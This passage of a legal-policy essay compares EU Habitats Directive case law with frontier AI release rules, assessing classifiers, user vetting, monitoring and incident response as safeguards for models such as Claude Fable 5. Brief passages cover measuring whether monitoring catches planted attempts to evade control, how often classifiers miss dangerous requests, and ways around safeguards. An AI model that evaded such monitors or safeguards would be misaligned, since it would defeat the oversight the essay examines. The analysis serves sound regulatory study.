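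The table compares the wording of the California code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, with the 22 July 2026 text of the US House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | S.B. 53 | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
| Property | More than $1 billion | The same, but a fall in the value of shares does not count |
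| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that is not publicly available, with the same weapons or cyber weapons |
| Loss of control of a model | A "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury | A critical safety incident in every case |
| Theft of a model's weights | A critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury | A critical safety incident in every case |

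The thresholds set how large a harm must be, but neither text gives a probability above which the risk becomes unacceptable. Each refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk, so it is unclear whether a 1% chance of 60 deaths would qualify.

The bill treats mitigation as acceptable if it is enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Article 6(3) excludes this kind of weighing. So although the bill defines a harm more precisely than most AI rules do, it does not forbid a release just because doubt about that harm remains.

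### Four things an AI rule could protect

A rule modelled on Article 6(3) would need a protected object that has, as the Lough Corrib pavement had, a baseline, something an inspector can measure, and an agreed point at which change becomes harm. AI policy has little of this so far. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, found no common definition or scale for deciding which AI risks are intolerable, although 16 companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds for them. Any judgment about how well a particular object would serve is therefore an inference rather than settled law or science.

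**Human life above a casualty threshold.** Only this one of the four has an agreed level of harm, at least in the sense that a state law and a federal bill contain the same number. That number is much more lenient than the standard in *Sweetman*. An incident that killed 50 people and damaged little property would fall below both thresholds, while the loss of half a per cent of a limestone pavement was enough to stop a road. Some leniency is probably unavoidable. If a single death counted, no product with hundreds of millions of users could pass, because somebody will eventually act on bad advice.

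Both American texts also partly set a baseline. They exclude information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, so a model is responsible only for what it adds. Other foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose models) don't count as "elsewhere". As with the 180 roads, if each new model were compared with the models already on sale, every release could add a little and pass.

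The indicator is the weak point. Before release, neither a safe model nor a dangerous one has caused any deaths, so a regulator has to measure something else, such as how much further novices get in a hazardous laboratory task with the model's help. Turning that result into an expected number of deaths takes a chain of guesses. Raman and colleagues observe that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range.

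**The security of critical infrastructure.** Power grids, water works and hospitals resemble a nature site more closely than anything else on this list. A government can name them one by one, and engineers already record outages, which provide a baseline and an indicator. But outage records measure reliability, and security is harder to observe because an intruder may stay in a water company's network for a year without interrupting the supply. Regulators could instead test whether a model can break into a replica of a protected network, provided they keep the replica up to date.

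There is no agreed level of harm for infrastructure, because the billion-dollar threshold fits it badly. A three-day blackout could cost a region more than a billion dollars in lost business while damaging very little property. A strict, testable objective for infrastructure might be that no model on general sale can get into a listed operator's control systems without expert help.

The two American texts differ on whether losing the ability to correct or stop an AI system is a harm in itself, a disagreement close to the one in *Sweetman*. Under S.B. 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only when somebody is hurt. Under the bill, the loss of control is enough, just as the loss of the pavement was enough in *Sweetman* without proof that the wider ecosystem would suffer. But the bill counts that loss as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to casualties or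 damage above the thresholds.

A developer can measure some of this ability. It can time the shutdown of every copy of a model that it runs, and count how often its monitoring catches a planted attempt to evade control. The baseline is less clear, because people already lack full control of some systems. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, for example, nobody can recall the copies. That loss is as permanent as the loss of the limestone. An objective requiring every model to remain stoppable would rule out all open-weight releases, including releases of harmless models. The legislature would have to say which models the objective covers, perhaps only those that could cause harm above some level.

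**The reliability of public information** is currently the weakest candidate. Nobody has a record of how reliable public information was before chatbots. Surveys measure people's trust in information, which may move in the opposite direction from its accuracy, and counts of AI-written articles show only how many there are. Neither American definition covers it. Raman and colleagues treat misinformation as a possible intolerable risk, but judged in 2025 that its effects had arguably not yet reached that level. Protecting reliability also raises a political difficulty that protecting limestone does not, because an authority would have to decide which information is reliable.

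The test is more promising for basic voting information. Election offices publish the dates of elections, the addresses of polling stations and the rules on who may vote. A tester could ask a model a thousand questions about them and count the answers that conflict with the official record. A legislature could set the error rate it will tolerate. This would protect very little of what people mean by reliable public information, much as Natura 2000 protects only some of Europe's limestone.

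### Whether a legislature can designate the object

A serious objection to borrowing the test at all is that, without an agreed object to protect, it would either forbid every widely used model or have no definite meaning. Suppose the law protected "society" from adverse effects. Any widely used model changes something that somebody values, so no developer could ever remove doubt about adverse effects. If the law instead left the object vague, developers and officials could define it so that the model left it intact. Something like this happened in Galway, where the planning board had the right figures and acknowledged a severe local impact but could still approve the road because "integrity" had no settled meaning.

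The natural reply is that legislatures can designate objects to protect from AI, as they designated sites for nature. Limestone pavement had no legal boundary either until governments listed it, Ireland proposed sites on scientific criteria, and the Commission adopted them. The Directive then gives a state up to six years to formally designate each site and set its priorities. A parliament could likewise list a few objects, set a baseline date and appoint a body to write the objectives.

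This answers the objection, because a protected object need not be a piece of land, and at least two of the four candidates, infrastructure and the ability to stop AI systems, could have usable objectives fairly soon. But the habitat cases also show that designation leaves everything outside the boundary to weaker rules, as it did for the new Galway road with the limestone pavement beyond the protected sites. A law that protected only the power grid and the ability to shut models down would not cover a model that made fraud easier.

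Designation is also slow. The Blackwater Callows got their own objectives 32 years after the Council adopted the Directive, and AI models change much faster than the swans at that site. An objective based on the attacks models could carry out one year might be obsolete the next. The responsible body would need to revise its objectives often, which would make it harder for developers to know in advance what they have to prove.

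Screening would also rule out less for frontier AI than it does for wind farms. An Irish authority can dismiss nearly all of the more than 27,000 Natura 2000 sites because they are too far from a wind farm to be affected. An AI regulator could not use distance this way for a general-purpose model, because people can use it anywhere. For narrow systems, the regulator could still dismiss objects that the system has no plausible way of harming. It could readily accept, for example, that a model that only transcribes speech will not take over a water company's pumps. But few objects would drop out at screening for a frontier model that can write software and operate a computer, so nearly every application would need a full assessment against the whole list.

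A legislature would also have to decide what happens while the objectives are unfinished. If it followed the Court's judgment of July 2026, no frontier model could be approved until they were ready. This would push the government to finish them, but any delay would hurt developers and their customers. Kokott's approach would let applications go ahead on the assumption that everything on the list is fully protected, which would give developers a reason to want the detailed objectives written. That approach would still work only if the legislature had adopted a list. For the Blackwater Callows, Kokott could use the Birds Directive and the site's data form to find out which birds to protect, but AI law has no equivalent of either.

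## A Dutch motorway and two Irish wind energy cases: when safeguards count

The ferry company's piling ban could not count at screening, but it could later help the terminal pass the no-adverse-effect test. The company's new mudflat could not help it pass. Three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, one from 2014 and two from 2018, explain why. They are directly relevant to AI because developers of frontier models usually claim that their safeguards will prevent serious harm, and seldom that a model is incapable of it.

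### New meadow for damaged meadow

The CJEU's *T.C. Briels and Others v Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2014), usually known as *Briels*, concerned the Dutch government's plan to widen the A2 motorway between 's-Hertogenbosch and Eindhoven. Official studies found that the road would dry out and acidify the soil of 6.7 hectares of molinia meadow, a damp grassland, in a Natura 2000 site. The minister planned to improve the water system elsewhere in the site so that a larger and better meadow could grow there.

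The Dutch and British governments argued that what mattered was the net result for the whole site. Advocate General Sharpston rejected this argument, as her colleague Tanchev (2018) later recounted in *Grace and Sweetman*. She agreed that an authority should consider the whole site, but said that a predicted net benefit would not undo the damage to the existing meadow.

The judges reached the same result. The new meadow would neither avoid nor reduce the damage to the old one, so it was compensation, even though it lay inside the same site. They added that the benefits of creating habitat are "highly difficult to forecast" and take years to appear. They also worried that authorities would get round the procedure by labelling compensation as mitigation.

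*Briels* also went further than the Galway ruling, whose formal answer covered only priority habitats. Molinia meadow is not a priority habitat, but the Court still found that damaging 6.7 hectares of it harmed the site's integrity.

In *Orleans*, a 2016 case, the promoters of a Belgian port project planned to create new habitat before the port destroyed 20 hectares of tidal mudflat and marsh. According to Tanchev, the Court treated the case like *Briels* because the new habitat was still incomplete when the authority assessed the project and nobody could be certain how it would turn out.

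### The hen harriers of Keeper Hill

The new meadow in *Briels* was plainly a replacement. *Grace and Sweetman* was a harder case because the habitat affected by the wind farm would move around even without it.

Two Irish state companies wanted to build 16 turbines at Keeper Hill in County Tipperary, inside an area of about 20,900 hectares protected for the hen harrier, a bird of prey. Hen harriers hunt over bog, heath and young conifer plantations, but avoid mature forest. As foresters fell and replant the trees, the hunting ground shifts from one part of the area to another.

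Tanchev set out the figures that the Irish courts had accepted. The wind farm would directly take 9 hectares. The birds were expected to keep 250 metres away from the turbines, so they would also lose the use of 162.7 hectares of hunting ground for as long as the wind farm operated. In return, the companies would restore 41.2 hectares of bog and manage 137.3 hectares of forest so that it always stayed open enough for hunting. But 14.2 hectares of the restored bog lay within 250 metres of a turbine.

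The Irish Supreme Court was satisfied that the plan would at least maintain the amount of suitable habitat and probably increase it. The planning board argued that this was prevention, since the birds would never be short of hunting ground. The Dutch government supported the board and argued that losing land the birds were not using did no harm in itself.

Tanchev disagreed. Land that did not suit the birds this year might suit them in ten years, so it was part of what the state had protected. The plan would provide hunting ground elsewhere but did not deal with the loss of land around the turbines. And when the board gave its consent, no one could be certain that decades of forest management would work as intended.

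In July 2018 the Court ruled against the board. Under its standard, as quoted by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, an authority may take a measure into account only when it is "sufficiently certain" that the measure will contribute effectively to avoiding harm, and so guarantee beyond all reasonable doubt that the project will not damage the site's integrity.

This is a severe result for a plan that would probably have left the birds with more habitat, but it is easier to defend if one doubts the forecast. A turbine starts keeping the birds away the day it is built, whereas the forest helps them only if somebody manages it properly for the life of the wind farm.

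### Silt and 300 mussels

The third ruling, the CJEU's *People Over Wind and Sweetman* (2018), concerned an underground cable that would connect another Irish wind farm to the grid. Silt from construction could reach the River Nore, home to a rare freshwater pearl mussel. About 300 adults were left, down from as many as 20,000 in 1991, and the mussel had reportedly not reproduced since 1970 because silt on the riverbed prevents the young from surviving.

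The developer was Coillte, a state-owned forestry company that was also one of the developers at Keeper Hill. Under Irish rules, Coillte was itself the public authority that screened the cable. Its consultants reported that silt or concrete from the works could harm the mussels if it entered the streams. Coillte still decided that the cable did not need an appropriate assessment, partly because the design included protective measures. The Irish High Court noticed that these measures were weaker than those the planning board had required for the wind farm.

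The Court of Justice held that an authority may not take such measures into account at screening. A project that needs them is likely to have a significant effect without them, and the Directive requires a full study of any project likely to have such an effect. The full study is also where authorities should examine closely whether the measures work. If authorities credited the measures at screening, developers could avoid that examination, and the public could lose its right to take part in it.

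Under these rulings, a safeguard counts only in the appropriate assessment, and only if it avoids or reduces the harm itself and its effect is certain enough on the day of consent. Several measures may together remove the doubt, even if none would do so alone. An explanation in which the safeguard fails stays in *M*, the set used earlier for the cockle ruling, until evidence rules it out.

### A deluge of paperwork?

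Planning lawyers disliked *People Over Wind*. Since 2008, English courts had let authorities consider mitigation at screening, and Pinnock, in *The ECJ on Habitats Regulations Assessments*, called that approach common sense. He expected a great many reports concluding that a project was harmless once its mitigation was in place, which would be "a truly pointless exercise". Some councils had already suspended planning decisions and local plans.

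Dunn and Ashwell also warned in *Habitats Directive* that developers might give a safeguard a second purpose so that they could present it as part of the design. An English judge had already accepted that limits on where and when licence holders could cull badgers were integral to the cull. He thought it defied common sense to assume that people would cull where they did not propose to.

Pinnock is right about cases in which everyone knows the safeguard works. But his argument assumes that the full assessment will find nothing wrong, and the assessment is supposed to check that. The mussel case is a poor example of pointless paperwork. The company that wanted the cable had cleared its own project near a species close to extinction, relying on weaker measures than those already required next door. In *New rulings on habitat regulation assessments*, Andrews thought the extra assessments looked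 at first like a mere inconvenience. He saw a deeper difficulty in the certainty that *Grace and Sweetman* required once an assessment began.

The Court has since removed some of the trivial cases. In *Eco Advocacy*, a 2023 ruling about a housing project in Ireland, it held that an authority may consider a drainage system at screening if the system is standard in all such projects and the developer did not add it to protect the site. The drainage was required by the county development plan, which had itself undergone an environmental assessment. This is a sensible compromise, because somebody had already examined the measure before the developer relied on it.

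### Screening a model without its safeguards

If an AI law copied these rules, screening would be based on what a model can do with its safeguards removed. A developer could not avoid a full assessment by pointing to a filter, however good, and would have to show in that assessment that the filter works.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, is a useful example because the same model was released in two forms. In its system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The other form, Claude Mythos 5, has relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. These include cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

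Screening Fable 5 would therefore mean testing something close to Mythos 5. Even that test might understate the model's abilities, because Anthropic lifted only some of the safeguards. Screening would also have to disregard the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Although that training is part of the model, its purpose is to reduce harm, and each developer designs its own.

The practitioners' complaint would also apply to AI. Suppose a bank builds a customer service assistant on a frontier model. Without safeguards, the model can write malicious software, so the assistant would need a full assessment even though customers only ask it about their mortgages. *Eco Advocacy* suggests that a law could avoid this by requiring every such product to run behind filters that the regulator had already assessed. Those filters could then count at screening.

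The badger case could support a more doubtful shortcut. A developer could argue that its choice of users is part of the project, so the regulator should screen a model meant for 20 partners on the assumption that only those partners will use it. That is reasonable if the limit is physical, for example if the model runs only on a computer in one laboratory. If the limit depends on passwords and promises, it is a safeguard like any other and belongs in the full assessment.

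### What an assessment of Fable 5 would examine

Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests to the model. The article *Behold Mythos!* lists the subjects they flag: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Fable 5 can then refuse the request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and users see a message when that happens.

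For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing known flaws in code. The difficult requests are in the middle, because a defender testing a network does much of what an intruder does. Anthropic therefore added a "safety margin" by having the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. This margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

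All this is mitigation in the sense of *Briels*, because a blocked request does not produce the harm. When the classifiers catch a request, the user can get no more dangerous help than the fallback model, Opus 4.8, can give, so the regulator could assess that weaker model's answers separately. However, the fallback does nothing about requests that the classifiers miss.

The regulator would therefore need to know how many dangerous requests get through. CMOtech UK reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this figure measures how often the safeguard interrupts users, not how many dangerous requests it misses. A classifier that flagged 5% of sessions at random would have a similar fallback rate and miss about 95% of the dangerous sessions.

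Anthropic also uses access controls, safety training and monitoring, and several layers can be much better than one. If the classifiers miss one dangerous request in a hundred, and the model's own training misses one in a hundred of those that reach it, one in 10,000 gets through. But if the requests that get past the classifiers also tend to get past the model's training, the figure could be as high as one in a hundred. An assessment would have to test the layers together, because testing each one separately would not show which figure is closer.

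Another problem is that the line between allowed and blocked requests moves. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but allows it to find the rest. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around the safeguards works similarly. In one example, a technique that made a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but scores zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

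This is reasonable for a company deciding what to sell, because blocking help that everyone already has would mostly hurt defenders. But as a legal baseline, it would allow the same gradual loss as the 180 roads across the limestone.

The safeguards can also change. Anthropic states that it may adjust the classifiers in response to feedback. According to the system card for the successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic lets users at every access level look for vulnerabilities in source code, although it also widened the safety margin. Under a rule like Article 6(3), consent based on one set of safeguards should not cover a looser set.

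### Mitigation, compensation and promises

The table's classification of six common measures is inferred from the rulings. "Promise", which is not a legal category, here means a measure that might prevent harm but whose effect nobody can establish on the day of consent.

| Measure | Category | What the regulator would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Mitigation | How many dangerous requests they miss, including when people try to evade them |
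| Vetting of users | Mitigation | That outsiders cannot get in and that approved users can be trusted |
| Staged release | Mitigation for the stage now proposed, a promise for later ones | That the first stage is safe on its own |
| Monitoring after release | Usually a promise | That it stops the harm before it happens |
| Incident response | A promise, or compensation where it repairs damage | That the response is fast enough to prevent the harm |
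| Defensive use of the same model | Mostly compensation | That it protects the particular systems at risk before release |

Vetting is the main safeguard for Mythos 5, Fable 5's twin, so Mythos 5 would need its own assessment. Success with Fable 5 would not help much, because its safeguards and users are different. Vetting can also fail. A VKTR headline refers to an unauthorised group that reportedly gained access to "Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI" within days of a launch. For Fable 5, Anthropic expects to block penetration testing and similar work until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. Under the certainty requirement, it would likewise have to keep the capability switched off until the vetting is good enough.

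Incident response begins after something has gone wrong. Anthropic invites security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards, and its draft severity scale would help it deal with the worst ones first. Both are useful, and a quick repair can prevent a second attack. But the repair doesn't help the first victim, and paying for that victim's losses would be compensation.

Defensive use is the most contentious entry. The argument for it is that the model finds flaws for defenders to fix, which makes society safer overall even if attackers also gain something. Anthropic cites a long-held view among security experts that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws does more good than harm. That may well be true, but like the argument about the meadows, it sets benefits in one place against harm in another. If the model helps someone break into one hospital, better security at 50 other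 hospitals does not prevent that break-in.

Some defensive work counts as prevention. Suppose Mythos 5 finds a flaw in a water company's control system and the company repairs it before Fable 5 goes on sale. Nobody can then use Fable 5 to exploit that flaw there, and an engineer can confirm the repair on the day of consent. The developer could claim credit only for repairs that operators had completed, not for those it expected them to make, much as the Belgian port could not rely on its unfinished marsh.

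### Why monitoring alone would not pass

The closest precedent is a case about a coal-fired power station at Moorburg in Hamburg, described in ELAW's *European Commission v. Federal Republic of Germany*. The station's intake of cooling water from the Elbe killed fish migrating to protected areas upstream. A fish ladder at a weir was supposed to make up for the losses by helping other fish reach their breeding grounds. The German authorities stated in their own assessment that only several years of monitoring could confirm whether the ladder worked. In 2017 the Court held that Germany had broken the Directive by approving the station, because nobody could guarantee at the time that the ladder would work.

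A developer that promised to release a model and watch for misuse would be in the same position, or a worse one. The monitoring might show after a year that the model was safe, but the regulator has to know before release. If it showed that the model was unsafe, the harm would already have happened. Monitoring can also miss harm, for instance when someone asks the model for instructions and carries them out elsewhere.

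Monitoring can contribute when a measurement triggers a specific protective action. The Moorburg station, for example, was also to reduce its activity whenever the oxygen in the river fell below a critical level for fish. The Court listed this among the measures designed to prevent harm, although those measures were not enough to justify the approval.

An AI developer could similarly suspend an account as soon as its systems detected an attack in progress. If an attack on a power company takes three days of work with the model, and tests show that the monitoring reliably detects and stops such attacks within an hour, the regulator could count the monitoring as a safeguard. It could not do so if the danger lay in a single answer, because the user would have read the answer before the account was suspended.

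## The Doel nuclear reactors: permitting harm for an overriding public interest

A project that fails the no-adverse-effect test, even after the authority has taken its safeguards into account, can still go ahead under the exception in Article 6(4). In 2019, in a case about two ageing nuclear reactors in Belgium, the Court of Justice considered how strong the public interest must be for the exception to apply.

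### Ten more years at Doel

In 2003 the Belgian parliament decided to phase out nuclear power by closing each station after 40 years, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-411/17* (2019). Doel 1, on the river Scheldt near Antwerp, stopped producing electricity in February 2015, and Doel 2 was due to stop that December. That June, parliament allowed both to operate for about ten more years because it was worried about the electricity supply. The government and the owner, Electrabel, later agreed on €700 million of modernisation work.

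Parliament had not first carried out the environmental assessments that EU law requires. Two environmental associations challenged the law in Belgium's Constitutional Court, which referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. Belgium protects this part of the Scheldt for its fish, and Cenevska (2021) notes in a commentary on the case that one protected site there also has 350 hectares of alluvial forest, a priority habitat.

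The Court held that the law and the works together were a project that needed an appropriate assessment. The works would physically alter the power stations. The law did not mention the works, but parliament must have known that the extension required them. The environmental risks were comparable to those of starting the reactors for the first time. The assessment was required even though a parliament had given the consent and one reactor still needed a further permit.

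By analogy, a parliament that approved a particular AI model by statute would still need the assessment. It is less certain that renewing an expired approval for an unchanged model would need one, because the Court relied on the works at Doel. According to ClientEarth's *Advocate General recommends CJEU to correct its environmental impact assessment case law*, Advocate General Kokott had gone further and recognised that even an extension without physical changes needs an environmental impact assessment. The cockle ruling also supports requiring an assessment when an AI approval is renewed, since it treated each year's licence as a new project although the fishermen had not changed their methods.

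The Court accepted that keeping a country supplied with electricity at all times is always important enough to weigh against conservation. But where a project may affect a priority habitat or species, Belgium could rely only on the need to prevent "a genuine and serious threat" of an interruption. Kokott similarly distinguished guaranteeing a minimum supply from satisfying demand in general. She thought it reasonable to expect a state that aims to satisfy general demand to consider importing electricity.

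Cenevska objects that the Court made security of supply an overriding interest "by default" and gave no guidance on recognising a genuine threat. She argues that once a government has established such a threat, it effectively has "carte blanche". But the stricter ground of public safety does exclude some claims. Spain also cited security of supply in an earlier case about open-cast coal mines in brown bear habitat, and the Court did not accept it as a matter of public safety.

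### An unlawful consent that stayed in force

The Belgian law was unlawful without the assessments, but closing the reactors at once might have caused a power shortage. The Court therefore let national judges keep such a law in force, if domestic law allows it, only when there is a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply that the state cannot deal with in any other way, including by buying power from its neighbours. The law may stay in force only as long as it takes to correct the breach. A late assessment must also cover the damage the project has already done.

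In March 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the law but kept its effects until 31 December 2022 at the latest. It found that Belgium could import only limited amounts of electricity, partly because neighbouring countries were closing power stations of their own. The court's president, Lavrysen, reports in the presentation *Case C-411/17, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen* that the 2021 consultation, which included neighbouring countries, drew 9,552 responses. The associations had won, but each reactor could keep running until the 2022 deadline, when at least seven of the ten extra years they had challenged would be over.

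An AI developer could benefit from the same kind of delay. Suppose a court annuls a model's approval after hospitals have come to depend on it. Under the Doel conditions, the hospitals could keep using it only if switching it off would seriously interrupt care and no other model could take over in time. Many uses would fail that test because customers could return to an older model. But the conditions also give developers a reason to make themselves hard to replace. To guard against this, Kokott had proposed that nobody should create new faits accomplis in the meantime, such as further investments. A court could similarly let hospitals already using the model continue while barring new customers. If the developer had already published the weights, annulment would achieve very little.

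### Why the assessment comes first

The EU's general directive on environmental impact assessment lets a state skip the assessment in an exceptional case if the project is urgent enough, but Article 6(4) of the Habitats Directive does not. The Court reasoned that an authority that has not studied the damage cannot weigh it against a public interest, compare alternatives or design compensation.

The Commission's notice in the Official Journal of the European Union adds that the exception is also available when the assessment leaves doubt about whether harm will occur. The authority must still identify precisely the damage that the state would have to compensate for. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could seek the exception if its tests had shown that a model might help criminals break into unpatched hospital systems, even if nobody knew how often they would succeed. A developer that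 had barely tested its model could not seek the exception by arguing that a race with a competitor left no time for tests.

### Project Glasswing as an alternative to general release

After the assessment, the authority must establish that no feasible alternative would serve the project's aims with less harm. For a frontier model, the obvious alternative is to give access only to vetted partners.

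Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced access for 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and for more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company had no plans to release the model generally. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announced access for about 150 more organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

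The programme makes it hard to argue that defending against cyberattacks requires general release, though this depends on how the authority defines the aim. A few hundred organisations can do a large part of the work if the aim is to repair the software that everybody shares, but not if it is to let every clinic and town council check its own systems. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced tools. A developer would prefer the wider aim, so the authority should define the aim before it considers the developer's plan.

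Even the wider aim may not justify selling the model to the general public. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them. More users would find more flaws, but attackers would also gain if repairs did not keep pace. There are also options between limiting access to 200 organisations and opening it to everyone. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer blocking classifiers for those who qualify.

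The authority would also have to assess the risks of vetted access, and consider not releasing the model, which would leave the flaws for someone else to find. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Its partners' head start was therefore temporary, and an authority that had rejected general release in April might have had to reconsider by the end of the year.

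### Three claimed public interests

If no alternative is good enough, the authority considers whether an overriding public interest justifies the release. Cyber defence is the interest closest to the one in the Doel case, since an attack on a power company can also cut off electricity. It would probably qualify under the ordinary ground. Under the stricter ground, the government would need evidence of a specific, serious threat that the release would help prevent.

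It would also have to limit the release to what the defence required. In a case about sea dykes at Leybucht in Germany, which predates the Habitats Directive, the Court accepted flood protection as a reason to reduce a bird reserve, as long as the builders kept the works to a strict minimum. By that reasoning, a real need to defend hospitals could justify giving hospitals access, but not launching a consumer product on the same day.

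Medical benefit has a firmer basis in the Directive's text, because human health is one of the grounds available even for priority habitats. The Court has accepted that supplying drinking water can qualify on this ground, but that irrigation in principle cannot. A claim that a model will one day help to cure cancer is much less definite than a supply of drinking water. Even a developer with good evidence would probably have failed the earlier test for alternatives, because it could give the model to research hospitals and drug laboratories without releasing it to the public.

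The third claimed interest is keeping ahead of a rival state. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic wrote that the US and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A state's security is a public interest, but a company's market share is not, and the Court has allowed the expansion of a business to qualify only in exceptional circumstances. But a lead in capability does not depend on selling the model to the public. Anthropic made its statement while withholding a model from general release, and a government can use such a model without letting its rivals buy access. General release would need a further justification, for example that the developer cannot pay for its next model without the revenue. An authority could then ask whether public funding could replace that revenue.

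### Fourteen favourable opinions out of fifteen

How governments have used this exception gives some indication of whether they would use an AI exception sparingly. The record is old and incomplete. McGillivray (2012), in *Compensating Biodiversity Loss*, studied the 15 opinions that the Commission had published by July 2011 on projects affecting priority habitats or species. Only one was negative, rejecting an industrial and commercial development at Trupbach in Germany because there were alternatives. The Commission accepted motorways, airports, a colliery, a high-speed railway, the expansion of Rotterdam's port and an aircraft factory in Hamburg. Every favourable opinion involved an economic justification.

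Most uses of the exception do not need an opinion from the Commission. From 2007 to 2010, governments notified it of 21 projects, roughly five a year across the EU. This low number may partly reflect weak assessments, since a project whose study finds no harm never needs the exception. The Commission had complained that assessments were "frequently vague and too general".

The environmental lawyer Ludwig Krämer, whom McGillivray cites, thought that none of the favourable opinions would survive scrutiny by the Court of Justice. He also found that politicians at the highest national level had intervened over six of the projects. Because the opinions are not binding, environmental groups cannot challenge the opinions themselves in court. The record suggests that the exception is easier to obtain than its wording implies, at least when a national government wants the project.

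### The competition argument

Competition could make an AI exception much broader. Any developer can say that its rivals will soon release something just as dangerous, so refusing its own model would sacrifice the benefits without preventing the harm. Any government can say the same about a rival state. They could make these claims about nearly every frontier model, so an authority that accepted them would rarely apply the original rule.

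The argument is weakest when one authority controls all the competitors. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and releasing any one of them would cause nearly as much harm as releasing all five. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release will add almost no harm if the other four go ahead. If the authority accepts this argument from each, it approves all five and allows harm it could have prevented by refusing them all. Competition between developers under the same authority is therefore no reason for an exception.

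The argument is stronger between states, because no authority can refuse a foreign model that criminals can reach from abroad. Refusing a model at home may then deprive the country of useful defences and prevent little harm. But this mainly supports giving the model to defenders early, as Glasswing did. To justify general release, the government would have to show that restricted access was not enough, with evidence about the rival's model and when it was likely to appear. Like Belgium's permanent interest in electricity, a general reference to a race would not provide the evidence of a threat that the stricter ground requires.

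Defenders of the exception can reply that governments will permit some harmful projects regardless of the law, and that Article 6(4) requires them to do so openly. A minister would have to publish a finding that the model may cause serious harm, explain why restricted access would not be enough, and defend the decision in court. No American official has to do this today, because testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

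This is a good argument for having an exception, but it assumes that someone checks the reasons given for using it. At Doel, two associations and a constitutional court did so, and even then the reactors stayed open. An AI law would need to give associations at least the same right to sue. It would also need faster courts, because the Doel case lasted more than four years and a frontier model may be obsolete within one.

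### Harm that nobody can compensate

The final condition is compensation. Under the Commission's notice, the state has to restore or create habitat, and should normally do so before the project does irreversible damage. When this is not possible, for instance because a new forest would take many years to grow, the notice advises authorities to consider extra compensation for the loss in the meantime. Paying money to individuals or into a fund does not count as compensation, even if the fund later spends it on conservation. The state should also not rely on measures that have no reasonable guarantee of success.

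Practice has been looser. McGillivray found three favourable opinions on projects whose compensation plans were not yet final. One was for the aircraft factory in Hamburg. A new habitat was supposed to support 1,000 northern shovelers, a species of duck, but later counts were closer to 50. The Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany in 2006 and closed them a year later, apparently because of measures that Germany had planned but not carried out.

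Under a similar AI rule, an insurance fund for victims of cyberattacks would not count as compensation. Better security at some hospitals might count as compensation for a higher risk at others, if it were in place before the release. Such an exchange makes sense in nature law because the aim is to protect a network of sites, and a species may do as well in a new marsh as in the old one. For AI, a legislature would have to decide whether the rule was meant to protect the hospital system as a whole or each patient, because this kind of compensation fits only the first aim.

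Irreversible harm is hard to deal with even under nature law. In its 2007 guidance, the Commission advised authorities to seriously consider not building when a project would damage rare or slow-growing habitats, but it did not say that any habitat was impossible to compensate for. When Germany expanded an airport near Karlsruhe, it was unsure it could replace the one priority habitat affected, and seems to have offered generous areas of other habitats to make up for this. McGillivray considers this a dubious interpretation of the Directive.

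Nothing could compensate for a worldwide, irreversible harm such as an engineered pandemic, because nobody can replace the dead and no unaffected place would remain in which to make up the loss. If an AI law kept the compensation condition and applied it strictly, the exception would be unavailable for such harms, however strong the public interest. A government might still want to use the exception if a pandemic had already begun and a dangerous model could help design a vaccine. Even then, it could give the model only to a few vaccine laboratories.

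## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: release decisions in the United States in 2026

No law in the United States requires developers to get a public body's approval before releasing a frontier model. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw a model already on sale and persuaded OpenAI to postpone a public launch.

### From a voluntary review to a forced withdrawal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which they and the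 government choose together. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

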